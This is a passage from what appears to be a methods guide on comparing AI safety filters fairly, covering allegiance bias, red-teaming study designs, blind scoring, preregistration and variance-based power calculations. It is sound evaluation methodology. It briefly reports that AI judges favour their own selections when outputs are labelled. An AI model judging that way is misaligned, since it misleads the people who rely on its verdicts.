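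Two people should code the ties independently before they see any results, because a coder who knows which method won may search harder for ties to it. For *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, two investigators read only the introduction, methods and references of each trial. They agreed on 216 of 240 trials and discussed the rest with a third researcher. AI papers often name the winning method in the introduction, so giving coders only the authors' names, employers and earlier publications would be safer.

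For each technique, the coder records the strongest tie that applies:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Author | Someone on the paper helped invent the technique |
| Same employer | Someone on the paper worked for the organisation that built it |
| Earlier work | Someone on the paper had extended or promoted it, but did not help invent it |
| Neutral | None of these |

A team that invented both of the techniques it compares has no obvious reason to favour either, so it counts as neutral. Coders should also score the allegiance of people other than the authors where they can. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* scored therapists, trainers and supervisors as well as researchers, and the equivalent in AI safety would be red-teamers and raters.

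The main analysis needs one number per paper, so papers by X's authors get +1, papers by Y's authors get −1, and neutral papers get 0. Nobody knows how strong the two weaker ties are, so giving them half a point each would be a guess. In Dragioti's analysis of 240 psychotherapy trials, odds ratios in trials with weaker ties, such as having only trained the therapists, were 0.64 times as large as in trials without allegiance, with an interval of 0.31 to 1.30. The analyst should therefore keep the weaker ties as separate categories, or leave those papers out of the main analysis and check whether adding them changes the result.

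### Putting the results on one scale

Attack success rates from different papers start from different levels, so a drop of ten points can mean different things. A common solution is to use log-odds. The odds are the number of successful attacks divided by the number of failed ones, and for two defences the comparison is:

advantage of X = ln(odds of success against Y) − ln(odds of success against X)

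If attacks succeed 30% of the time against Y and 19% against X, X's advantage, measured as a log odds ratio, is about 0.6. If no attack succeeded against one of the techniques, the analyst can add half a success and half a failure to each technique's counts, since zero has no logarithm.

Log-odds don't correct for differences in judges or numbers of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that attacks written in less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword search judged them and 2.7% when an AI model did. The analyst therefore has to record each paper's judge and number of attempts, and either adjust for them or compare only papers that match on both. Only matching is realistic with a handful of papers.

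Most papers report results for several models or datasets, and the analyst should decide in advance how to combine them. Buchka and colleagues found that the newer method's win rate was 30 percentage points higher in its inventors' papers than in neutral ones when they took one overall ranking per paper, and 22 points higher when they counted every test separately. Averaging within each paper is the simplest choice, and it avoids treating ten results from one team as independent evidence.

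### A worked example

Suppose nine papers compare filters X and Y. X's authors wrote three, Y's wrote three, and neutral teams wrote the rest. The last column converts each average into a success rate against X, assuming attacks succeed 30% of the time against Y.

| Who wrote the papers | Code | Average advantage of X | Success rate against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's authors | +1 | 0.6 | 19% |
| Neutral teams | 0 | 0.2 | 26% |
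| Y's authors | −1 | −0.2 | 34% |

The analyst then fits a straight line:

advantage of X = neutral estimate + slope × code + error

The slope is 0.4, so each step towards X adds 0.4 to its reported advantage. The neutral estimate, which is the line's value at a code of 0, is 0.2. X looks somewhat better than Y, but by only a third of the advantage its developers report.

A plain average of the nine papers would also give 0.2, but only because X's authors and Y's authors wrote the same number of papers. If X's authors had written six of the nine, neutral teams two and Y's authors one, the plain average would be 0.42, while the regression would still give a slope of 0.4 and a neutral estimate of 0.2.

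Nine papers give only imprecise estimates, however. If papers with the same code typically differed by a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95% interval would run from 0.11 to 0.69 for the slope and from −0.04 to 0.44 for the neutral estimate. The analyst could be fairly confident that results depended on who wrote the paper, but still unsure whether X was better. Real averages will rarely fall on a straight line as these do. If the results from X's authors differ from those of neutral teams by much more than the results from Y's authors do, the analyst should estimate the two gaps separately.

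### What the slope cannot tell

The slope may reflect the inventors' skill with their own technique as well as allegiance bias. If X's inventors are simply better at setting it up, 0.6 is a fair estimate for a company that hires them, and 0.2 is closer to what everyone else will get.

Released code lets a neutral team run X exactly as its authors did. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) proposes also testing each method in the study design that the other method's authors chose. If X, run from its authors' code, wins on their tests but loses on the tests Y's authors chose, the choice of tests explains more of X's reported advantage than skill in running X does.

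Unequal effort is harder to see in a published comparison. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on SMOTE, a 2002 technique that creates artificial examples of rare cases for a model to learn from. The inventors of one variant picked its best result from 294 configurations but tried only two for SMOTE. In 35 of the 71 studies whose designs the reviewers examined, researchers used results on the test data to choose the new method's settings or the amount of artificial data.

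Other fields have similar problems. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than conventional methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the conventional methods performed. Ritzert found that in 67.1% of graph-learning papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than it had in an earlier paper.

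An analyst can borrow Ritzert's check and look up the best published result for Y when X's authors wrote their paper. A much lower figure for Y in that paper suggests that they tuned Y badly, provided that both papers ran the same test. The analyst would learn more from a record of how many configurations the authors tried for each technique, how much computing they used and how many attempts each attack got. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much a single figure can leave out. The share of requests on which an attack's best configuration succeeded was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share on which at least one tested configuration succeeded.

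Unpublished failures can create a slope even if every published test is fair. Suppose that X's true advantage is 0.2 no matter who tests it, and that results vary by chance around that value with a standard deviation of 0.4. If each technique's authors publish only when their own technique wins, X's authors will report an average advantage of 0.40 for X, and Y's authors will report an average advantage of 0.26 for Y. With equal numbers of papers on each side, the slope is 0.33, which is most of the 0.4 slope in the worked example.

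Re-runs by teams that commit to publishing whatever they find would help, as would registering comparisons before running them. Among the SMOTE studies that proposed a method, only one had registered its protocol in advance, and only that one reported no advantage for its own method. This suggests that registration may matter, but one study cannot show that it made the difference.

### When neutral papers are missing

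The other 68 of those 69 studies all ranked their own method best overall, though 41 reported some exception. A method that won in its own paper then lost, in every later study that included it, to the method that study proposed. These wins cannot produce a ranking, and the regression would fail on them too.

If X's developers wrote every paper, every allegiance code is +1, and a regression cannot separate X's true advantage from allegiance bias. An average advantage of 0.6 over Y could mean a true advantage of 0.6 with no bias, 0.2 with a bias of 0.4, or zero with a bias of 0.6. More papers of the same kind would only make the 0.6 more precise.

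Adding papers by Y's authors is of limited help. If X's authors report an advantage of 0.6 for X and Y's authors report −0.2, the midpoint of 0.2 is the true advantage only if both sides exaggerate equally. If X's authors exaggerate by 0.6 and Y's by 0.2, the techniques are equally good. Papers by Y's authors are probably also scarce, since Y is often the older technique and its inventors may have moved on to other work before X appeared.

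Psychotherapy researchers run into the same problem. Dragioti and colleagues had to drop nine of their 41 eligible meta-analyses because every trial in them showed allegiance. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that readers should treat any evaluation in the paper that introduces a method as provisional. When a method has no other evaluations, someone has to run a neutral comparison, because no statistical adjustment can replace it.

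According to Intharah and colleagues, György Kovács tested SMOTE against newer methods under one protocol in 2019, covering 85 methods and 104 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ten best-ranked methods averaged between 0.901 and 0.904. The best method for each of four learning algorithms beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. In the papers that introduced them, new methods had beaten SMOTE in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner, but that rate doesn't show how small the advantage might be.

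### What an evaluation report should disclose

Most of the guesswork in this procedure comes from facts that the evaluators knew and left out. Only 24 of the 71 SMOTE studies gave standard deviations, for example, which an analyst needs in order to give precise results more weight. Silence about ties is a particular problem because a coder cannot safely read it as neutrality, so a team with no stake should say so. An evaluation report should answer these questions for every technique it compares, including the rivals:

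| Question | What to state |
|---|---|
| Who built it? | The inventors and their employers, and their ties to anyone who planned, ran or wrote up the evaluation |
| Who attacked it? | The number of red-teamers, their experience and employers, and who attacked which technique; for AI red-teamers, the model and version |
| Who judged the answers? | The people or model, their error rates for each target model, and whether they knew which technique they were judging |
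| With what instructions? | The full text given to red-teamers and raters, including the definition of a harmful answer |
| With how much time and effort? | Hours worked, attempts per request, configurations tried, computing used and the rule for stopping |
| With what stake? | Pay, bonuses, shares, earlier work on the technique, and anyone's right to approve the text |
| With what results? | Successes and attempts for each red-teamer and target model, variation between runs, copied scores, and any planned comparisons left out |

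## Assigning people to methods so that the two can be separated

An evaluator planning a new study can decide who will build, attack and judge each technique, instead of having to infer allegiance from who wrote which paper. She can assign the work so that differences between people do not coincide with differences between techniques.

The cheapest option is usually a crossed design in which every member of one team uses every method. It needs few people because each person serves as their own comparison. This controls well for differences in general skill, but it cannot reveal a preference for one method that the whole team shares. Detecting that takes at least two teams with opposite preferences, which costs more.

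### Running a crossed design

A company comparing four filters could have each red-teamer attack all four in random order, without knowing which is which, and rest between sessions. OpenAI ran a similar campaign for *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, at five settings that varied its computing power for reasoning. The researchers hid the setting, randomised the order and rotated the red-teamers. They separately scored transferred attacks, which had worked at one setting before someone tried them at another.

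Hiding the filters' names keeps a red-teamer from going easy on one she admires. The code names should differ from person to person, or the red-teamers will soon tell one another that filter B is the weak one.

Participants need rest because the work is tiring. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each attacked a model for 45 minutes, managing about four attacks, and then rated six kinds of workload. They rated effort and mental demand highest, and one person asked to stop ten minutes early. At that pace, testing four filters would take each person three hours and yield only 16 attacks, so the sessions should probably be held on separate days.

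Red-teamers should not choose which harmful requests to work on, because someone who picks easy ones will look skilled. Walwyn and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem in therapy, with 16 therapists who each gave two therapies. When each therapist's patients tended to have a similar outlook for recovery, the estimated variance between therapists was about 1.05, although the true value was 0.1. With random assignment, the estimate was 0.07. The problem was worse when staff matched patients to therapists after learning which therapy each patient would get. The chance of missing a real difference between the therapies then rose from 6% to 66%. Walwyn and colleagues therefore recommend randomly assigning each patient a therapist and a therapy together, as a pair. In red-teaming, one random draw would give each harmful request a red-teamer and a filter.

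A red-teamer who tries the same request on every filter can reuse whatever worked before. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) avoided similar carryover in an experiment where people solved and graded reasoning problems. The researchers divided 60 problems into four groups and rotated the groups among four tasks, so nobody saw the same problem twice. An evaluator can rotate four groups of requests among four filters in the same way. Each person then tries different requests on each filter, but the team as a whole tests every filter on every group equally often.

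### Carry-over from one session to the next

Even with fresh requests, a red-teamer applies what they learned on one system to the next, which is called carry-over. Suppose a newcomer succeeds 20% of the time against either of two equally good filters, X and Y, and practice raises this to 30% in the second session. If everyone attacks X first, the results will be 20% for X and 30% for Y, and X will look better. If half the team starts with X and half with Y, both filters will average 25%.

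*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) used both arrangements to study how AI help affects security work. In a phishing task, the researchers randomized whether each participant worked first with the AI or alone. In a harder task, detecting network intrusions, they gave everyone the same order, partly to avoid fatigue. But a fixed order does not reduce fatigue, and it puts the effects of fatigue and practice in the same condition, where an analyst cannot separate them from the effect of the AI's help.

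Four filters have 24 possible orders, and a small team cannot use them all. A Latin square needs only four. It is a grid in which each filter appears once in every row and once in every column:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Order 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Order 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Order 4 | D | A | C | B |

The evaluator recruits red-teamers in multiples of four and randomly assigns equal numbers to each order, so every filter comes first, second, third and last equally often. In this square, each filter also comes directly after each of the others once. But in a simpler square that just rotates the letters (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), B comes straight after A whenever it is not first, so anything people learn from attacking A has its full effect on B's results.

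Balancing the order removes the effect of general practice, but not the effect of lessons that help against only one filter. For example, people who attack X first might learn from its refusals which words trigger it and score ten points higher against Y as a result, while people who attack Y first learn nothing that helps them against X.

| Order | Success against X | Success against Y |
|---|---|---|
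| X, then Y | 20% | 30% |
| Y, then X | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 20% | 25% |

The filters are still equally good, but Y looks five points worse. A gap between the filters that depends on their order is a warning sign. An evaluator who sees it can use only the first sessions, when nobody had learned anything, and in this example the result is then 20% for both filters. This discards half the data and means comparing different people.

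Slower changes, such as red-teamers improving and new tricks circulating over a campaign of several months, need a different remedy. Walwyn and colleagues divide a trial into periods and have each therapist treat equal numbers of patients with each therapy in every period, for instance two patients per therapy. AI red-teamers avoid most of these problems because they can start on each filter with no memory of the previous one.

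### What crossing leaves mixed

A crossed design compares techniques within each person, so it fails if everyone shares the same preference or the same gap in training. Falkenström and colleagues quote one team whose therapists all favoured cognitive behavioural therapy and had to deliver a rival "they judged as noneffective". Such therapists might get similar results and still all do worse with the rival, so finding no differences between practitioners is no evidence that the comparison is fair.

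Falkenström and colleagues suggest asking each therapist, before the trial, how much they believe in each therapy, how skilled they think they are in it and which therapy they expect to do best. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* (2026), a plan for a trial in which each therapist delivers more than one therapy, includes an estimate of the therapists' preferences. If the practitioners who expected a method to do best also report the largest advantages for it, their preference or skill is probably affecting the results. If they all expected the same method to do best, the evaluator needs other practitioners.

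Falkenström and colleagues consider the crossed design the weaker choice for ordinary comparisons of two therapies. Their objection applies less to filters, because a red-teamer, unlike a therapist, can work without knowing which filter is in use. It applies in full when the practitioner operates the technique, as with a red-teaming procedure.

### When each person can use only one technique

Red-teaming studies often have to use a nested design, in which each person uses only one technique. Nobody can unlearn a technique, so a person trained in two will probably mix them, which makes the two look more alike than they are. A nested design is also unavoidable when a technique takes months to master, or when a company lets only its own staff use it.

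If the practitioners start without experience of either technique, the evaluator can randomly assign who learns which. That stops an inventor from picking the best people for her own technique. With few people, though, one group may still be more talented. Having everyone attack the same unprotected model before training would expose a large imbalance. A result that disappears when the analyst leaves out one person is also a warning sign. A nested study, in which each person uses only one technique, also cannot detect whether the difference between techniques varies from person to person.

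Random assignment makes less sense when practitioners are already specialists, a familiar problem in surgery. Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues (2005), in *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, surveyed surgeons in a crossed trial of two ways to mend a broken shin bone with a metal nail, one of which begins by widening the canal inside the bone (reaming). In the year before joining, the 74 surgeons who replied had done a median of 12 operations with reaming and two without, and 87% believed that reaming was better. They also acted on that belief, or on their greater experience. Of 498 patients assigned to the operation without reaming, 40 (8%) got reaming anyway, while only five of the 510 assigned to reaming (1%) got the operation without it.

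This can distort a trial even if each surgeon performs both operations equally often. Suppose two operations are equally good, and surgeons succeed 80% of the time with the one they know and 60% with the other. If 70% of the surgeons know operation A and 30% know B, the trial will show success rates of 74% for A and 66% for B. Requiring a few practice operations would not fix this, because surgeons keep improving for years. Devereaux and colleagues cite a study of 15,427 bowel operations in which patients died less often if their surgeon had at least five years of experience after training.

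Devereaux and colleagues recommend an *expertise-based trial*. It randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who specialises in operation A or one who specialises in operation B, so the surgeons performing each operation are experts who believe in it. Their survey supports the idea only indirectly. It shows a large imbalance in experience but not how much this changed the trial's result, and almost half of the 139 surgeons they contacted did not reply.

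The design is still nested, so the specialists in operation A may be better surgeons than the specialists in operation B. The conclusion also applies only to people with similar expertise, so surgeons who switch to the more successful operation without learning it properly cannot expect the same results.

*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 such trials, many of which did not handle these weaknesses well. The median number of practitioners was six for one treatment and five for the other, few enough that one gifted practitioner could affect the results. Only two trials adjusted their analysis for differences between practitioners, and only 12 stated what qualified someone to deliver each treatment. In a typical trial, 92% of patients received the treatment they were assigned. That fits the claim that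 specialists rarely switch, but the review had no group of ordinary trials for comparison.

An expertise-based trial would suit a comparison of two established attack methods, each with skilled users who did not invent it. For a new technique, the inventors may be the only experts, in which case the trial could not separate the effects of expertise and allegiance. Devereaux and colleagues restrict their proposal to established operations, since nobody has yet developed expertise in a new one.

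### Letting both sides test both techniques

When neutral experts are scarce, an evaluator can recruit people with opposite stakes. In a balanced design, X's team and Y's team each test both techniques on the same target model, with the same budget. Suppose X's team finds X ahead by 12 points and Y's team finds Y ahead by 4. Counted as leads for X, the results are 12 and −4. If each team favours its own technique by the same amount, then:

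X's team's result = true difference + bias

Y's team's result = true difference − bias

The true difference is the midpoint of the two results, (12 − 4) / 2 = 4 points, and the bias is half the distance between them, (12 + 4) / 2 = 8 points.

A neutral team can check whether the biases are equal, which the two results alone cannot show. If they are equal, the neutral team should find X ahead by about 4 points. If it finds X ahead by 10 instead, X's team exaggerated by 2 points and Y's team by 14, and the halfway figure understated X's lead. A neutral result well outside the range from −4 to 12 would suggest that the teams differ in something besides allegiance, such as how well they know the target model. The neutral team's estimate must be precise for the check to work, because a result with a margin of error of 8 points either way would fit almost any pattern of bias.

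The binge-eating trial by Wilson and colleagues comes close to this design, with investigators who had different allegiances. Results were broadly similar across sites, and after two years interpersonal therapy and guided self-help had both done better than a weight-loss programme.

A cheaper version has each side deliver only its own technique. *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders*, a plan for a small trial at two centres, gives each therapy its own trainers, supervisors and therapists. The two groups are matched on commitment, detail of manuals and hours contributed. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* also recommends having each therapy's supporters plan and supervise it. Falkenström and colleagues prefer this kind of collaboration between rivals to having each therapist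 deliver both therapies.

Giving each technique its own team should prevent the neglect of rival treatments that weakened many earlier trials. But a more capable team will then make its technique look better. Falkenström and colleagues admit that a lead researcher could also choose weaker therapists for the rival treatment.

### Separating skill from bias

The 8 points of bias in the balanced design could have arisen in two ways. Each team may have set up its own technique better than the rival's, or it may have tested its own more gently. To find out, each team builds both techniques, freezes the finished versions and hands copies to the other team. Both teams then test both sets. These are the leads for X in each of the four combinations:

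| | X's team tests | Y's team tests |
|---|---|---|
| X's team built both | 12 | 6 |
| Y's team built both | 2 | −4 |

The 12 and the −4 come from the balanced design, where each team tested what it had built. X's lead falls by 6 points along each row, where only the testers change, so each team's testing favours its own technique by 3. The lead falls by 10 down each column, where only the builders change, so each team's building favours its own technique by 5. These two effects add up to the 8 points, and the average of the four cells is again the true difference of 4.

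The 3 points are evaluation bias, because nothing but the testers changed. The 5 points are harder to interpret, because X's team may know X better, or it may have spent three weeks tuning X and an afternoon on Y. Records of the hours worked and the configurations tried help to distinguish skill from neglect, as does a rule that both techniques get the same number of hours and configurations. A company that would hire the inventors can also ask for a test of X as built by X's team against Y as built by Y's team, so that each technique has its best builder.

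The drop should be about the same in both rows. If X's lead falls by 15 points in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one, testers are probably treating their own team's work differently, which suggests they can recognise it.

Swapping the finished versions adds only a second round of testing, because both teams already had to build both techniques for the balanced design.

### Hiding the technique from raters

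In *blind scoring*, the rater does not know which technique produced an answer. Software can easily remove the labels and shuffle the answers. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, AI judges favoured their own selections only when they saw labels. But Cook and colleagues reviewed 43 trials, and only 12 were known to have hidden the treatment from the people who assessed the main outcome.

Removing the label does not help if the style of the answer reveals its source. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 AI models from 11 companies. They then asked other AI models to name the company behind each text, without a list to choose from. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35%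 or less of those from the other eight companies. They usually mistook texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude's.

Short, formal answers can also reveal which model wrote them. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) tested political analyses that models had written in assigned roles, with no names in the prompts. A fairly small classifier scored 0.978 out of 1 at identifying the model from statements it had not seen in training. Earlier work had conjectured that removing the names would be enough to hide the model's identity.

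Neither study tested whether judges change their scores when they recognise a source. But an evaluator who uses a Claude model to compare Claude with GPT should assume that the judge can identify which model wrote each output. Using a judge from a company with no model in the comparison at least removes the risk that the judge will favour its own company's model.

Two filters on the same model are harder to tell apart, because the answers share the model's style. Scorers can still identify a filter, for instance if it always refuses in the same sentence. The evaluator can replace every plain refusal with one standard sentence before scoring. Rewriting whole answers would hide more, but it might also change how harmful they are.

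To check whether blinding worked, the evaluator can ask raters to guess which technique produced each answer. If the two techniques are equally common, a rater who is only guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 out of 100 right. A higher score does not prove that blinding failed, because a rater who expects the filter to work may guess "filter" for every harmless answer and often be right. A fairer check uses only answers that received the same verdict. Among those, a rater who cannot recognise the filter will guess "filter" equally often whether or not it was on.

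### Fixing the analysis before seeing who won

An analyst can also favour a technique, for example by dropping a red-teamer whose results make it look worse. In a *blind analysis*, someone replaces the techniques' names with random letters, and the analyst decides on every exclusion and adjustment before learning which letter is which technique. Particle physicists often use a similar method. Shepperd and colleagues want blind analysis to become routine in software defect prediction, although they don't estimate how much bias it would remove. Blinding fails when the analyst can recognise a technique from its results, as with an unprotected model that scores 50 points worse than every filter. The analyst should get that model's data only after making the decisions about the rest.

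*Preregistration* means publishing the plan before collecting any data. The plan names the techniques, the people who will build and test them, the harmful requests, the number of attempts, the judge, the main outcome and the rule for stopping. Researchers running the two-centre trial of therapies for social anxiety published such a plan, which included how they would balance allegiance. The evidence that preregistration helps is thin, because it rests on one preregistered study of SMOTE that reported no advantage for its own method. Researchers can depart from a plan, as several did in the trials of therapies for adolescents with borderline personality disorder, so someone has to compare the plan with the final paper.

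### Opponents who agree on the test

Preregistration commits a team to its own plan, which may already favour its technique. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents write the plan together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for such projects, cites examples on topics including loss aversion, envy and ecology.

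The opponents should choose a test on which they expect different results. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) turned this into a procedure. AI agents representing rival theories proposed experiments, and the system ran the one it expected to be most informative. So far the procedure has been tried only in simulation, with results generated by a known model. People can apply the same rule without the software. If X's team expects X to win in long conversations and Y's team expects a tie, they should test long conversations.

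One of the best-documented cases comes from parapsychology. Marilyn Schlitz, who thinks there is evidence for psychic ability, and Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, had each tested whether people can detect an unseen person staring at them. Schlitz had found an effect and Wiseman had not. In *Experimenter effects and the remote detection of staring* (Wiseman and Schlitz, 1997), they therefore each ran the experiment in the same place, with the same equipment and procedure, on participants from the same pool. Each watched some of the participants over closed-circuit television while sensors measured electrical changes in the participants' skin.

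Schlitz again got a significant result and Wiseman again did not. However, Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, which is sympathetic to psychic research, reports that the two sets of results did not differ significantly from each other, so the study does not establish that the experimenter made the difference. In a second joint study, too, only Schlitz's result was significant.

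For a third study, Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues (2006) separated two jobs that one person had done before, dealing with the participant and staring. They crossed the two jobs, much as one could cross builders with testers, which gave four combinations. None produced a significant effect. In *Of two minds*, they could not agree on one explanation. Either something in the new study had disrupted a real effect, or the earlier results had come from chance or an unnoticed flaw. Chance or a flaw is much more likely, because the other evidence for such an ability is so weak.

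The collaboration narrowed the dispute, although it did not change either side's mind. After the first joint study, neither side could blame the other's laboratory, equipment or choice of participants. When the effect failed to appear, its main supporter was first author on the paper that reported the failure.

The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was less demanding, because each company used its own tests. If they had first agreed on a common set of tests and on what would count as a failure, neither could have gained an advantage from familiarity with its own. Shepperd and colleagues recommend joint studies by both sides so that each technique has someone who knows how to use it.

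## How many people to recruit and how to analyse the data

Suppose a company wants to know whether filter X or filter Y better reduces the harm in its model's answers. Red-teamers attack the model through each filter, and a rater scores the harm in every answer from 0 to 100. The company has to decide how many red-teamers to recruit and how many attempts to ask of each. The right numbers depend on how much scores vary between people and between attempts by the same person.

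### A model of the scores

The usual model treats each score as a sum of five terms:

score = mean + technique + practitioner + interaction + residual

| Term | Meaning | Variance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average score over both filters and all red-teamers | None (a constant) |
| Technique | How far this filter's average lies from the mean | None (a constant for each filter) |
| Practitioner | How far this red-teamer's scores lie above or below the average red-teamer's, with either filter | 10 |
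| Interaction | How much better or worse this red-teamer does with this particular filter than the first three terms predict | 5 |
| Residual | Everything else that affects a single attempt, including luck | 85 |

The technique terms are fixed, while the practitioner and interaction terms are random so that the conclusion also covers other attackers.

Each red-teamer has one interaction term for X and another for Y, so the true difference between the filters has a variance across red-teamers of 2 × 5 = 10, or a standard deviation of 3.2. If X reduces harm by 4 points more than Y on average, about one red-teamer in ten will still get more harmful answers through X than through Y. Some papers report the variance of this difference, as Coyne and colleagues did for therapists. Halving that figure gives the interaction variance used here.

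When each attempt simply succeeds or fails, the model predicts the log-odds of success:

log-odds of success = mean + technique + practitioner + interaction

This version has no residual term because it predicts only a probability, and chance decides the outcome. To calculate a variance share, analysts conventionally use a residual variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses this value. Suppose the average red-teamer succeeds 20% of the time and the practitioner term has a standard deviation of 0.7. A red-teamer one standard deviation above average then succeeds 33% of the time, and one equally far below succeeds 11% of the time. Without an interaction, the practitioner's share of the variance is 0.49 / (0.49 + 3.29), or 13%.

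### How precise each design is

Let P be the number of practitioners who use each technique, and n the number of attempts each of them makes with it. The variance of the measured difference between two techniques is:

crossed: 2 × (interaction / P + residual / (P × n))

nested: 2 × ((practitioner + interaction) / P + residual / (P × n))

The practitioner variance drops out of the crossed formula because a strong red-teamer raises the scores for both filters equally, whereas in a nested study the same person raises only one filter's scores.

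With P = 10 and n = 20, the crossed variance is 2 × (0.5 + 0.425) = 1.85, which gives a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 1.36. The nested variance is 2 × (1.5 + 0.425) = 3.85, which gives a standard error of 1.96. Both studies use 400 attempts, but the nested study needs 20 people instead of 10.

An analyst who ignores practitioners treats the 200 attempts on each filter as unrelated. The reported variance for the nested study is then about 2 × 100 / 200 = 1, so the standard error is about 1.0, roughly half the true value. As a result, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 32% of the time.

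Kahan and Morris (2013) simulated this error in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, using trials in which two treatments worked equally well and each had its own therapists. Analyses that ignored the therapists found a significant difference 13.6% of the time when therapists accounted for 5% of the variance, and 21.5% of the time when they accounted for 10%. Analyses that allowed for therapists found one about 5% of the time, which is the intended error rate.

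In Kahan and Morris's simulations, ignoring therapists in the analysis did no harm when each therapist treated equal numbers of patients with each treatment, but the simulated data included no interactions between therapist and treatment. In the crossed version of the filter study, an analysis that ignores practitioners gives a false positive about 15% of the time. Adding the practitioner term without the interaction raises this to about 18%, because it removes the differences in skill from the reported error but still leaves out the interaction.

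### More people or more attempts

More attempts reduce only the residual part of the formula. With ten people per filter and unlimited attempts, the nested variance is still 2 × 15 / 10 = 3, so the standard error cannot fall below 1.73.

| People using each filter | Attempts per person on each filter | Standard error, crossed | Standard error, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1.69 | 2.62 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.36 | 1.96 |
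| 20 | 10 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.04 | 1.76 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.73 |

In the nested study, doubling the number of people while halving each person's attempts reduces the error more than having the original people make ten times as many attempts.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit in tests of AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its answers into actions. When evaluators want to rank the underlying models, the scaffold has much the same role as a practitioner. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably the results ranked the models, on a scale from 0 to 1, in nine sets of tasks, each tested with two or three scaffolds. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

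To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs a standard error no larger than the difference divided by about 2.8, or by about 3 if it has fewer than 20 people. If each person makes 20 attempts on each filter they test, detecting a 3-point difference between the filters would take 19 people in a crossed study and 70 in a nested one (35 per filter).

The best balance between people and attempts also depends on what each costs. *Cost-efficient designs for three-arm trials with treatment delivered by health professionals* adds a cost for each professional to a cost for each patient, then searches for the cheapest combination with enough power. For a nested comparison of two techniques, the best number of attempts per person has a simple formula:

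n = √((cost per person / cost per attempt) × residual / (practitioner + interaction))

If recruiting and briefing a red-teamer costs $400 and each attempt costs $10, this gives about 15 attempts per person. The company should spend the rest of its budget on more people.

These formulas assume that everyone makes the same number of attempts. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, a small group of crowdworkers made most of the attempts. If every attempt gets equal weight, differences between the 324 crowdworkers average out no better than they would with 77 people who made equal numbers of attempts. The attempts were also spread unevenly across versions of the model, with 17,739 on one version and between 1,151 and 3,081 on each of the others.

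For uneven or very small studies, simulation is safer than a formula. The planner generates artificial data with the expected variances and a real difference between the techniques, then runs the planned analysis, repeating both steps perhaps 1,000 times. The share of runs that detect the difference is the study's power. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) used this method because it had only 12 independent groups, and standard formulas would have substantially overstated its power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate the output of language software, and concluded that many such studies were too small and would benefit most from having more people rate each item.

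### Estimating the variances

A planner has to guess the variances, but a finished crossed study can estimate them. An analysis of variance divides the variation in the scores by source and gives each source a mean square, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent comparisons behind an estimate. On average, the example would produce these values:

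| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | 9 | residual + 20 × interaction + 40 × practitioner = 585 |
| Interaction | 9 | residual + 20 × interaction = 185 |
| Residual | 380 | residual = 85 |

The analyst estimates the variances from the mean squares. The interaction variance is (185 − 85) / 20 = 5, and the practitioner variance is (585 − 185) / 40 = 10. To test whether the filters differ, the analyst divides the technique mean square by the interaction mean square. Walwyn and colleagues warn against dividing by the residual mean square, or by a blend of the residual and interaction mean squares, because both are too small and make the difference look more certain than it is.

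In R, the same model is `lmer(score ~ technique + (1 | practitioner) + (1 | practitioner:technique))`. If the outcome is success or failure, `glmer` with `family = binomial` replaces `lmer`. A nested study cannot separate the practitioner effect from the practitioner-by-technique interaction, so its model has only the practitioner term, which estimates the sum of the two.

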